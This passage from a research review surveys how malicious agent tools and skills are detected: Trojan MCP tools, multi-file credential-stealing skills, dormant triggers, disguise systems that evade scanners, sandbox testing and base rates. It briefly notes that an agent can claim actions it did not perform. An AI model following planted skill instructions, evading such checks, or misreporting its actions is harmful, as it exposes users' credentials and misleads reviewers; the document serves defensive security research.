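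Hu and colleagues then assembled three test sets. One has 1,300 standalone malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour, which do only the harmful act. For the other two, they collected 10,573 real Python tools from three public listing sites. They added a malicious function to 5,727 of these to make Trojan tools, and kept the other 4,846 unchanged as harmless examples. The added function runs every time an agent calls the tool. The researchers ran 130 of the Trojans by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harmful act.

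The Trojan set is less varied than its size suggests. It has about 440 tools for each behaviour but only 100 malicious functions to put in them, so each function that a scanner has to find appears in four or five tools, with different code around it.

### What six scanners caught

The table shows how often each scanner missed four of the 13 behaviours. Each pair gives the percentage for standalone tools before the slash and for Trojans after it. The false alarm rates combine Hu and colleagues' figures for 11 categories of harmless tool, covering 1,147 repositories.

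| Scanner | Downloading a program | Inserting false records | Occupying the GPU | Encrypting files | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 23% / 6% | 10% / 3% | 95% / 30% | 100% / 31% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 100% / 63% | 100% / 58% | 88% / 56% | 99% / 0.5% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 27% / 45% | 75% / 77% | 93% / 82% | 76% / 73% | 38% |
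| Cisco MCP Scanner | 7% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 96% / 64% | 100% / 68% | 100% / 62% | 97% / 59% | 36% |
| All six combined | 2% / 5% | 10% / 3% | 85% / 22% | 76% / 0.5% | 66% |

Bandit appears to be the best single scanner for most of the Trojans, but it also flagged 63% of the harmless repositories. The scanners examined whole repositories, so a Trojan counted as caught even if the warning concerned the legitimate code around the malicious function. Bandit would have flagged many of the Trojans even before the malicious function was added. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason why scanners often caught more Trojans than standalone tools. Another is that a malicious function may stand out more against legitimate code than it does alone. To separate the two effects, a test would have to count only warnings that point to the added function.

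By contrast, Cisco's scanner flagged only seven of the 1,147 harmless repositories but missed many malicious tools. Among standalone malicious tools, it missed 1% to 7% for each of the four behaviours that involve a network connection, and 91% to 100% for each of the other nine. This division was less sharp among Trojans. A registry could reject tools on this scanner's warnings and turn away few honest developers, although the share of warnings that are correct also depends on how rare malicious tools are. A clean result is only weak evidence that a tool doesn't delete or encrypt files.

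The combined scanner flags a tool if any of the six does. Averaged over the 13 behaviours, it missed about 26% of the standalone tools and 8% of the Trojans, and wrongly flagged two thirds of the harmless repositories. Hu and colleagues report its accuracy as 81.4%, the highest in the test. But about 86% of the items tested were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored about 86%.

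Their paper also says that even the combined scanner has difficulty detecting false records, hijacked processors and delayed responses, but its own tables mostly contradict this. The combined scanner missed 10% of standalone tools that inserted false records, 8% of those that occupied the main processor and 16% of those that delayed their response. For Trojans, the three rates were between 3% and 6%. In this group, the scanner often missed only standalone tools that occupied the GPU. The other standalone tools it often missed were those that encrypted files (76%), saved inputs in a local file (67%) or deleted local files (39%).

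The tools flagged in the harmless set do seem to be harmless. Two of the researchers inspected 200 randomly chosen tools that the combined scanner had flagged in that set and found no explicit malicious behaviour. Given the sample size, up to about 1.5% of the flagged tools could still be malicious, which would barely change the rates in the table.

### Why the scanners missed so much

VirusTotal failed because MalTool writes new code each time, so antivirus companies had no earlier sample to match. It raised no false alarms for a similar reason, since nobody had reported the harmless tools as malware either. VirusTotal is still useful against copies of known malware, and attackers do reuse code, but a clean result for a new tool provides almost no information about whether the tool is safe.

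Most of the other misses occur because the harmful acts consist of ordinary operations. In the test, credential harvesting meant finding and reading a settings file. The false record was one new row in a database. Saving data for later theft meant writing the tool's inputs to a log, and occupying the GPU meant using more than half of its capacity for over five seconds. Legitimate programs do all of these things. For example, a program that edits photographs with an image model could easily meet the GPU condition.

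As with password managers and backup programs, whether such an act is harmful depends on whether the user wanted it. A scanner cannot tell this from the standalone tools, because they contain the act and nothing about its purpose. Some of the miss rates for these tools therefore reflect ambiguous examples as well as weak scanners. A scanner that flagged every function that writes to a log would do better in this test, but a registry could not use it because it would also flag harmless tools.

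This explanation is weaker for the Trojans, which come with a description and a legitimate function. One of them sends an email as requested but also sends the recipient, subject and text to another server. A reviewer who reads the description has good reason to question the extra transfer. Yet each of the three scanners with language models missed about 63% of the Trojans, averaged over the 13 behaviours. Evidently, these scanners did not reliably use the relevant context even when they had it.

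A determined attacker could probably make tools that are harder to detect than MalTool's. Hu and colleagues checked that the code worked and varied, but they did not revise it to avoid any scanner. Li and colleagues did this for descriptions, using a detector's verdicts as feedback to rewrite them automatically. Hu and colleagues also did not aim to make the code hard to read, and Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) find in *Beyond Prompt Injection* that static audits remain weak against deliberately obscured code.

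However, Hu and colleagues did not test any system that runs a tool in isolation with an agent and watches what it does, which might have caught many of these tools. Their own verifier ran the functions and observed the harm in every one it accepted, but it had the advantage of being set up to check for a specific harm, with the right files already prepared.

The tests also covered only Python. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of working MCP servers are written in Python. Most servers therefore use other languages, and the results for JavaScript servers suggest that miss rates could differ for those.

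### Comparing the stated purpose with the code

Hu and colleagues, like Weibo Zhao, propose that scanners compare a tool's description with its code. This directly addresses the problem of ordinary operations, because a scanner can use the description to distinguish a password manager from a calculator.

Shi and colleagues built such a checker, called DCIChecker. They treat a tool as inconsistent if

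(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

Here Φ_claim is what the description says the tool does, and Φ_act is what the code does. Ψ_claim is the set of side effects the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set the code produces. A mismatch in function counts in either direction, but a side effect counts only if the description omits it. A tool that promises to search cloud storage but searches only the local disk is inconsistent. So is one that finds the right file but also uploads the user's query without disclosing it.

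DCIChecker first collects the tool's main function, the project's helper functions up to three calls away, and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. It then prompts a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the study) twice, once to judge whether the description and the code are consistent and once to judge whether they are inconsistent. If the answers contradict each other, the model is given a further prompt to compare the reasons for each and decide.

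The wording of the question had a large effect. Shi and colleagues tested the prompts on 400 tools from real servers, of which human reviewers judged 197 inconsistent. The prompt that asked about consistency found only 47.2% of those tools. The prompt that asked about inconsistency found all of them, but about 21% of its warnings were wrong. The full procedure found 97.5%, and 4% of its warnings were wrong. If a registry relies on a single question to a language model, its miss rate may therefore depend heavily on the wording.

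The miss rate in ordinary use is probably higher than the 2.5% that this test implies. Shi and colleagues sampled 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. It had flagged only 1,907 of the 17,030 tools with a usable description, so flagged tools are heavily overrepresented in the sample. Reviewers found five inconsistent tools among the 200 that it had passed. If that proportion holds for all the tools it passed, DCIChecker overlooked roughly 380 inconsistent tools and correctly identified about 1,830, a miss rate of about 17%. This estimate rests on five cases and could be well off in either direction.

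A more serious problem for vetting is that the descriptions of legitimate tools often don't match their code. The 1,907 flagged tools were about 11% of those with descriptions, and 35% of all servers had at least one. The most common fault, found in 35.4% of cases, was a description that listed functions missing from the code. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Such mismatches are more likely to come from carelessness than malice, and a registry that treated them all as attacks would reject about one tool in nine.

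Undisclosed side effects, which made up 24.8% of the cases (about 470 tools), are more relevant to security. One tool was described as converting PDF files on the user's own machine but uploaded them to an outside service. Another, which was supposed only to repeat a message, added a secret key to its reply. Even so, the developer may just have documented the tool badly, so a reviewer still has to judge intent. But a few hundred tools are few enough for people to examine, and an honest developer can resolve the mismatch by correcting the description.

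Shi and colleagues also made 280 artificial mismatches by altering examples in which the description matched the code. DCIChecker found all 40 tools that leaked data and 39 of the 40 that made undisclosed changes to the system. Bandit found 31 of the 40 leaks and Semgrep found nine. Of the scanners built for agent tools, Agent Scan found five and MCP-Shield found one. DCIChecker did worst on vague descriptions, such as a tool that offers to "process local files", and found only 26 of 40. A dishonest developer can easily avoid a contradiction by keeping the description vague. Of the 19,200 tools collected, 2,170 had no description, which leaves nothing to compare with the code. A registry could deal with both problems by refusing to list a tool until its description is specific.

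None of these test sets included MalTool's Trojans. The mismatches came from real servers and from edits made for research, and the people who wrote them were not trying to mislead a language model. The results show that a model can compare a description with code fairly well under those conditions, but not how well DCIChecker would detect a Trojan whose author wrote the description and code comments to evade such a check.

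### Connecting evidence across a whole skill

A skill may spread its harmful behaviour across several files. *MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supposed troubleshooting aid. Its instructions tell the agent to gather diagnostic files, its configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the collection, and its script uploads everything. Each file looks plausible for troubleshooting, so the theft becomes clear only when a reviewer follows the credentials from one file to the next.

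Their detector, also called MalSkills, first lists sensitive operations anywhere in the skill, such as reading a file, running a command or contacting a server. It uses 2,665 Semgrep rules for program code and a language model for prose and unusual code. At this stage, the model only extracts evidence and doesn't judge whether the skill is malicious. The detector then builds a graph that connects each operation to the files, addresses and data involved, which extends taint analysis from code to written instructions. Finally, it compares the graph with known malicious patterns and uses a language model to assess the connected operations.

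Wang, Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 malicious skills from the history of the skill registry ClawHub and 100 popular harmless ones. They ran five existing scanners on the same skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 4 of 97 | 22 of 94 |
| Caterpillar | 18 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
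| MASB | 91 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Nova-Proximity | 96 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Cisco's totals are lower because the researchers left out skills that it labelled only as suspicious. Skill-Sec-Scan and Nova-Proximity each flagged a larger share of the harmless skills than of the malicious ones, so in this test a skill that either tool flagged was less likely to be malicious than one it passed. Liu and colleagues used MASB to find their 157 malicious skills. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that it was meant for a large survey, not as a finished detector. They could still obtain 57 of the 157 skills, and the public version of MASB detected only six of those.

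MalSkills missed slightly more malicious skills than Cisco's scanner but raised far fewer false alarms. Cisco's 4% miss rate is surprising, because the same product missed 55 of 65 malicious skills (85%) in the comparison by Etteib and colleagues. The samples differed, and the two teams may have used different settings. Quoting a single miss rate for a scanner can therefore be misleading.

The researchers also removed parts of MalSkills to measure what each contributed. Without the Semgrep rules, it missed 73 malicious skills. Without the language model's final assessment, it missed 18 and flagged 49 of the harmless skills. Removing the model's search for sensitive operations added only one miss, and removing the comparison with known malicious patterns changed nothing. On this benchmark, most of the benefit came from using fixed rules to find sensitive operations and a language model to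 judge what those operations meant in combination.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the design. The headline result used GPT-5.3-Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MalSkills missed 30 malicious skills and flagged 14 harmless ones. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it missed only five but flagged 24 harmless ones. A registry that changes the model behind its scanner should measure both error rates again.

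The miss rate is probably higher in practice. Every malicious skill in the benchmark came from an attack that somebody had already discovered, which favours the kinds that are easy to detect. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but slightly altered copies from the same attacker may remain, so 100 files may represent fewer than 100 separate attacks. The skills that MalSkills missed tended to work through persuasion, for instance by using documentation to send users to an outside download. A detector that works by connecting sensitive operations finds few of them in such a skill.

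Wang, Wang and colleagues also ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven public registries. It flagged 620, and reviewers judged 400 malicious, a precision of about 65%. The registries had not yet confirmed these findings when the paper appeared. Nearly 90% of the 400 stole data, and 262 came from three registries that already had security checks. Nobody reviewed the skills that MalSkills didn't flag, so the number of malicious skills it missed is unknown. Many of the other 220 flagged skills downloaded and ran an installation program from elsewhere, which legitimate skills also do. To decide whether one of these skills is malicious, a reviewer has to obtain the program and find out what it does.

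## Running a tool in isolation before approving it

An attacker can write password-stealing code in many ways, but the tool still has to read the password and send it somewhere. Dynamic analysis runs the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains nothing of value, and can record those actions. If the tool downloads a program, the sandbox can also record what that program does.

### A sandbox test, step by step

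Liu and colleagues tested skills this way in their census of 98,380 skills. They gave each skill its own Docker container, an environment whose files and processes are separate from the rest of the machine. Each container had 2 GB of memory, and each test stopped after 60 seconds. The team recorded outgoing traffic but did not forward it, so no skill could attack anyone. However, this also prevents a skill from downloading a second program from its author's server, so the reviewer never sees what that program would have done. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes the same problem with the protective sandboxes in coding agents. When a sandbox blocks an action, the steps that depend on it never run.

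Next, the team planted fake credentials, including API keys (passwords for online services) and SSH keys (which give access to remote machines). They gave the API keys the kind of names developers usually give real ones. A calculator has no reason to touch these keys, so if one appears in its outgoing traffic, the reviewer has strong evidence of theft, and nobody has lost anything because the keys are fake.

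The reviewer then has to trigger the tool. For an MCP server, this can mean calling each tool with test inputs. Skills are harder to trigger fully. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the problems they labelled in SKILL.md files, so running only the bundled scripts would leave most of those problems untested. The team started each skill through its documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write a typical, an unusual and an adversarial request for it. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs.

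If an agent carries out the skill's instructions, the choice of model also affects the result. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, which may fail to complete steps that a current agent would manage. A more cautious model may refuse those steps. Either way, the log will contain no sign of harm, even though another user's agent might still cause harm by following the same instructions.

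While the tool runs, monitoring software records network traffic, file changes, and system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. Encryption can hide the content of the traffic, so SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox for skills described in *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), decrypts it inside the sandbox. The agent's own account is weaker evidence than these records because an agent can claim to have done something it did not do. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) therefore bases its verdicts on recorded events and fixed rules.

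The reviewer compares the record with rules and with the tool's documentation. *AgentSpy* has rules against reading credentials, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted locations, gaining extra privileges, and contacting untrusted domains. These rules can be used for any task, but a password manager would break the first one because it needs to read credentials. Liu and colleagues flagged a skill for human review if it sent out a fake credential, contacted an undocumented address, decoded and ran hidden code, or unexpectedly tried to gain administrator rights. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code.

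### From 98,380 skills to 157

Running every skill would have been expensive, so Liu and colleagues used static checks to choose which ones to run. They searched scripts for suspicious code patterns and had GPT-5.2 look for manipulative instructions in SKILL.md files. The table shows how many skills remained after each stage and what share of them the team eventually confirmed as malicious.

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share confirmed as malicious |
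|---|---|---|
| Collected from two registries | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Flagged by static checks | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Flagged in the sandbox | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 100% |

The sandbox greatly shortened the list of suspects, but about four in five of the skills it flagged remained unconfirmed, so human review was essential. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157 skills, which supports the verdicts, but they already knew the researchers' conclusions.

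Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for the full pipeline and at most 1.1% for static checks alone, but the two figures are not comparable. The 99.6% comes from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious, while the 1.1% applies to registries where malicious skills are rare. The 1.1% is for Cisco's Skill Scanner, on the generous assumption that it caught every malicious skill.

The set was also easy for this pipeline. Its malicious half came from the 157 skills the pipeline had already confirmed, and its harmless half came from skills that had passed the static checks. Reviewers disagreed about 12 of the skills chosen for the harmless half and replaced them, which removed some doubtful cases. The precision figure also doesn't match the reported errors. An average of 0.6 false alarms in each of five rounds makes three in total, which alongside 150 correct detections would give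 a precision of 98%. The shares in the table are a better guide to what each stage contributed.

### Triggers that did not fire

The pipeline left 4,130 candidate skills unconfirmed. Two researchers examined a random sample of 413 to find out what the pipeline had missed. They judged 4.9% (about 20 skills) to be legitimate security tools and 1.9% (about eight) to be attacks. These attacks stored something in one session and used it in a later one, so a test limited to a single session could not catch them.

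The other 93.2%, or about 385 skills, contained dormant triggers, conditions that the sandbox did not meet within 60 seconds. Some depended on a delay, others on administrator rights, the name of a company's live server or data saved in an earlier session. One confirmed malicious skill, Stealth Ops, downloaded its second program only if it had administrator rights on a live server outside working hours.

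If 1.9% of all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates were attacks, the pipeline missed about 78. It would then have caught 157 of 235 malicious candidates, so its recall (the share of malicious tools it catches, or 100% minus the miss rate) would be about two thirds. This estimate is based on only about eight skills, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 35 to 155 missed attacks, or a recall of about 50% to 82%.

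Even these figures hold only if none of the dormant skills is malicious. The main text of the paper refers to dormant triggers, but its appendix calls the same group "dormant malware". Plenty of harmless programs, such as nightly backups, also wait for a condition. If all the dormant skills were malicious, the candidates would include about 3,850 more attacks and recall would be below 4%. The true recall is probably in between, but the census does not show where.

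The estimate also leaves out the 94,093 skills that the static checks did not flag. The researchers ran only about 160 of these, which they considered for the harmless half of the test set. An attack among the rest never reached the sandbox, so recall across the two registries could be much lower than recall among the candidates.

### Creating the conditions for hidden behaviour

A longer time limit would catch an attack that starts after two minutes, but not one that needs an email account the sandbox doesn't have. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) therefore prepares a separate environment for each test. It uses a language model and findings from static analysis to identify what a skill might do, writes a task to trigger that behavior, and supplies the files, fake credentials and saved data the task needs. If the skill expects an application such as Gmail, the sandbox provides a simple imitation.

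*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the skill caused the harm. It first works out which files, accounts and actions a skill needs for its advertised purpose, then searches the skill's text and code for anything that might go beyond those needs. Next, it builds two test environments, one with only what the task requires and one that adds a decoy, such as a private file unrelated to the task. An agent performs the same task in each environment, once with the skill and once without it.

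Comparing these four runs can separate several causes. If the agent reads a file with or without the skill, the skill is not responsible. If the agent reads it only when the skill is enabled, and the advertised task doesn't require it, the system looks for evidence that the action was completed and that something in the skill explains it. When Li, Ying and colleagues removed the runs without the skill, the average false alarm rate rose from 3.2% to 10.0%.

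One skill in their test promised to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. The researchers put decoy files in the folder and did not confirm, but the skill deleted them anyway. When the agent did the same task without the skill, it left the files alone. The test set labels this skill malicious, but a careless developer could have made the same mistake, and a sandbox can show what a tool did more reliably than why its developer wrote it that way.

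In tests of SkillSentry, which runs the skill, and Skill Vetter, which has a language model read the whole skill without running it, running the skill helped most when somebody had tried to hide what it did. On MalSkillBench, a collection of malicious and harmless skills, SkillSentry caught 94.7% of the malicious ones and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. Skill Vetter, a much simpler scanner, did about as well, catching 98.7% and flagging 3.9% in its better configuration. But on four sets of malicious skills that researchers had deliberately disguised, the same configuration of Skill Vetter caught between 0% and 22%, while SkillSentry caught between 76% and 100%.

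Running skills without guidance from the static findings caught only 8% of malicious skills on one benchmark and 4% on MalSkillBench, though the samples were probably small, given the round percentages. Ordinary tasks seldom met the conditions that triggered the hidden behaviour. Static analysis can therefore help decide what to test in the sandbox, as well as which tools to run.

SkillSentry has a separate verdict, "unresolved", for skills whose suspicious behaviour it couldn't test. *From Instructions to Exploits* likewise records a result as inconclusive if the agent refused, the test ran out of time or the monitoring was incomplete. A registry that records these cases as passes would treat an inconclusive test as evidence of safety.

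### SkillDetonate

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an evasion system called SkillCloak to disguise 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what they did. With one form of disguise, more than 90% got past each of eight scanners. The researchers then built SkillDetonate, which runs a skill in a sandbox and evaluates the actions it causes, regardless of its appearance.

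SkillDetonate applies taint analysis to a running skill. When the skill or the agent opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, the sandbox returns a unique marker in place of the secret. If a program reads marked data, the system treats every file that the program later writes as tainted, even if the program compresses or encrypts the data first. The agent sees only the marker, so if the marker appears in something the agent writes, the system can trace it to the original file.

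A skill fails the test if sensitive data reaches an outside address that isn't on an approved list, or if the skill writes outside permitted folders or installs or runs programs from untrusted sources. If the skill writes new instructions for the agent during the test, the system has the agent carry out those too.

Ji and colleagues compared SkillDetonate with Cisco's scanner and with a language model simply asked whether each skill was malicious. They tested all three on the artificially made malicious skills in SkillJect and on real ones from MalSkillBench. The table gives the share each method flagged, to the nearest percentage point.

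| Skills tested | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Language model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillJect, original | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| SkillJect, disguised with SkillCloak (average of two forms) | 96% | 15% | 65% |
| SkillJect, disguised by a different method | 89% | 85% | 38% |
| Real malicious skills, original | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| Real malicious skills, disguised with SkillCloak (average of two forms) | 87% | 10% | 68% |
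| Harmless skills (average of three forms) | 2% | 11% | 14% |

The 97% detection rate is the average for SkillJect skills in their original form and the two SkillCloak forms. Including the other disguise lowers it to 94.8%. The 2% false alarm rate is three false alarms in 150 tests of 50 harmless skills, each in three forms. On the harmless skills in their original form, Cisco's scanner also flagged 2% and the language model flagged none, so SkillDetonate's advantage in false alarms depends on the disguised versions. The test included no harmless skills from public registries, where the false alarm rate may be different.

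Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on real malicious skills that nobody had disguised further. The selection of real skills also favoured a sandbox, because Ji and colleagues started with 703 and kept the 622 whose harm they could reproduce on a single Linux machine. If the other 81 count as misses, SkillDetonate caught about 78% of the 703 skills in their original form. A registry has to assess such skills too, so it would need another method for them.

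Most misses among the real skills occurred because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not carry it out. Others occurred because the skill needed a working server, an account or an access key that the sandbox lacked, and a few tests ran past the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues propose training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would skip, but they have not built one.

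In tests without taint analysis, SkillDetonate caught almost as many SkillJect attacks, but its false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16% because it could no longer distinguish a skill that only read a sensitive file from one that sent it out. When the agent did not carry out instructions that the skill wrote during the test, detection of one of the disguised forms fell from 95.3% to 30.0%.

SkillDetonate's results are hard to reconcile with the 4% that SkillSentry's unguided runs caught on MalSkillBench. The two teams may have used different parts of the collection, and Ji and colleagues removed skills that their sandbox could not reproduce. SkillSentry also counted an action only if it was completed and went beyond the skill's advertised purpose, while SkillDetonate flagged any breach of its fixed rules.

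SkillDetonate took an average of 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. When Liu and colleagues looked at the ecosystem again later in 2026, they found about 1.24 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in their first census. Testing all of them at SkillDetonate's speed would take one sandbox six years, or 100 sandboxes about three weeks. A large registry could do this once, but it would also have to test new skills and updates.

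### Combining sandbox records with other evidence

A sandbox produces a long record that a person or program has to interpret. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a record helps a language model judge whether a skill is malicious. The study used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills and varied only the evidence the model received.

| Evidence given to the model | Malicious skills missed (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
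|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 26 | 21 |
| Content and static findings | 52 | 3 |
| Content and sandbox record | 17 | 5 |
| Content, static findings and sandbox record | 12 | 5 |

The sandbox record reduced both missed detections and false alarms. Static findings alone made the model flag so few skills that it missed twice as many malicious ones, but they helped when the sandbox record was also available. Some of the false alarms could be correct, because many of the skills labelled harmless came from a public list and nobody had checked them individually. The researchers also ran each skill only once and reused the record, although the agent in the sandbox chooses what to try and another run could produce different evidence.

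That agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had orders not to complete dangerous actions, only to record them. The system therefore needs a way to weigh an action that happened against one that the agent declined to take. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for severity. The system multiplies this by 1 if the sandbox recorded the action, by 0.85 if the skill clearly called for a dangerous action that the agent blocked, and by 0.45 if the only evidence is a remark by the agent. It raises the score further if several independent records confirm the action. The adjusted scores e₁, e₂, … then give a total of

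S = min(100, eₖ + 0.1 Σ eᵢ + B),

where eₖ is the highest score, the sum runs over all the others, and B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. The small weight of 0.1 prevents a large number of minor warnings from adding up to a serious one. The researchers chose these weights by judgement and did not test how much the results depend on them. The total is not a probability, so a skill with 80 points is not 80% likely to be malicious.

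### Why no test can settle every program

Better sandboxes will miss fewer attacks, but no test can give the correct answer for every possible program. Fred Cohen proved this for computer viruses in the 1980s, and his argument also applies to malicious tools. Suppose a scanner could correctly classify every tool as harmless or malicious. Someone could then write a tool that runs the scanner on itself, does harm if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "malicious". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such scanner can exist.

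The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953. Under Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it. Sending credentials to an outsider is such a property, if everything a program sends counts as part of its output.

The reason is a connection with the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Take any program P that sends nothing, and write a tool that runs P and then sends out the user's credentials. Then

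the tool sends the credentials ⇔ P stops.

A scanner that could always detect credential theft could therefore determine whether P stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Sandboxing has the same problem in practice. If P is still running after 60 seconds, the reviewer cannot generally tell whether it would stop a second later or run forever.

Checking every state that a program might reach is possible in principle, because real computers have limited memory, but there are far too many states for this to be practical. Ji and colleagues conclude that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every behaviour that an attacker has made conditional. Skills are even harder to test, because what happens also depends on the model that reads them.

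However, these proofs rule out only a method that gives a verdict on every program and is never wrong. A scanner can still be right about nearly all the tools that people publish, and the proofs don't show how high its miss rate must be. The misses in these studies had more ordinary causes, such as a 60-second limit, a missing account or an agent that ignored an instruction, and engineers can make all of these less common.

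A registry can also avoid wrong approvals by accepting only tools that it can prove harmless, but it would then reject many safe tools. Harmlessness is easier to prove if the registry restricts what tools can do. For example, a tool without network access cannot send a password to an outside server, whatever its code contains. Monitoring after installation also avoids part of the problem, since a monitor only has to detect a harmful action when it starts, not predict it.

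A reviewer can get a definite answer to a narrower question, such as whether a tool contacts an unknown address within 60 seconds given certain inputs, files and accounts, by running the tool under those conditions. If it does, the reviewer has evidence that holds whatever the tool's description says. A pass covers only the conditions tested, so a registry that publishes one should also publish the time limit, inputs and accounts it used.

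## How common malicious tools are, and how many false alarms a registry can bear

A registry can predict how many warnings it will have to handle if it knows its scanner's error rates and its base rate, the share of its tools that are malicious. Published estimates of the base rate range from roughly 0.1% to 17%. A scanner that is useful when 17% of tools are malicious can be almost useless when only 0.1% are.

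### Counts of malicious skills

These estimates are all for skills. The lowest come from three large studies: a census by Liu and colleagues, a registry scan by Etteib and colleagues, and another registry scan by Wang and colleagues, who built the MalSkills detector.

Security companies that examined ClawHub in early 2026 found much larger shares. In Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), a researcher and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and judged 341 malicious. Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh, and its reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Bitdefender Labs found early on that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed carried malicious payloads.

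| Study | Registries | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etteib and colleagues | LobeHub, Skills.sh, ClawHub | 131 of 134,934 | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest, skillsmp.com | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven registries | 400 of 150,108 | 0.27% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, Skills.sh | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | ClawHub | 824 of about 10,700 | 7.7% |
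| Koi, first audit | ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |

Part of the gap comes from how the registries obtain their skills. ClawHub hosts what people upload, and according to Snyk, a publisher there needed only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account. The two registries in Liu and colleagues' census mostly crawl public code repositories, which probably brings in many ordinary skills for every malicious one. The share of malicious skills still differed between those two, at 0.19% for skillsmp.com and 0.08% for skills.rest.

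Timing matters even more, because one attacker can change a registry's base rate within days. Koi attributes 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign, which used professional-looking documentation to persuade users to install malware presented as a prerequisite. Without that campaign, six of the remaining 2,522 skills were malicious, or 0.24%, close to the shares in the large collections. In the census, one actor was behind more than half of the skills confirmed as malicious, and leaving that actor out lowers the malicious share to 0.07%. By mid-February, Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub had more than doubled, but their share had fallen because the registry had nearly quadrupled in size.

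The studies also count differently. Liu and colleagues' 0.16% leaves out skills whose triggers never fired in the sandbox. If every such skill among their candidates were malicious, the share would be about 4%. Snyk's 1.9% is also a minimum, because the team did not have time to review every skill its detectors had flagged (*Technical Report*, 2026). It also counted copies of the same malicious skill separately if they had different names or publishers, which gives a mass campaign more weight. Including the 80 offensive security tools that Etteib and colleagues left out would raise their malicious share from 0.10% to 0.16%.

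Koi and Snyk used their findings to promote their scanners, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise high numbers. However, Koi published the names of all 341 skills, so others can check its count. The 0.16% and 11.9% figures are each plausible for the registry and date they describe, and a registry planning its defences should consider both.

### Why the "risky" shares are so much larger

Snyk found at least one security flaw of any kind in 1,467 skills (36.82%), including access keys left in the text by mistake and features that read outside web pages. These findings don't support Snyk's headline figures of prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. Snyk's own breakdown puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills. Only 534 skills (13.4%) had a flaw that Snyk rated critical, which is still seven times the number its reviewers confirmed as malicious.

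Marketplaces' own scanners flag similarly large shares of skills. In *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills and compared the scan results that three marketplaces publish. The scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. If Koi's figure of 7.7% malicious was still roughly right for ClawHub, at most about one in six of the flagged skills there was malicious, even if the scanners caught every malicious one.

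Holzbauer and colleagues then examined high-risk alerts for skills with an available GitHub repository. They checked whether the rest of the project's code and documentation supported what the skill did, and whether the project had the age, activity and popularity of an established one. Of 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and repository, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This percentage applies only to the flagged cases, though the abstract could be read as applying it to all skills. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a malicious publisher may control the whole repository and can write documentation to match the skill.

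Many false alarms come from rules that match ordinary programming. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's Skill Scanner reported a standard Python function for preparing search patterns as code injection, fake passwords in test files as leaks, and routine clean-up commands as destructive. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library for research agents, reports the same problem from a publisher's side. Three rules for data theft systematically flagged skills that read their own access key and contacted their own service, which is how many online services work. Other rules produced 449 findings about groups of skills, and one of these rules treated nearly every skill that reads data as part of a possible theft chain. But a similar rule also flagged a real problem, which the developers fixed, so a publisher can't safely dismiss every alert of this kind.

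### Calculating precision

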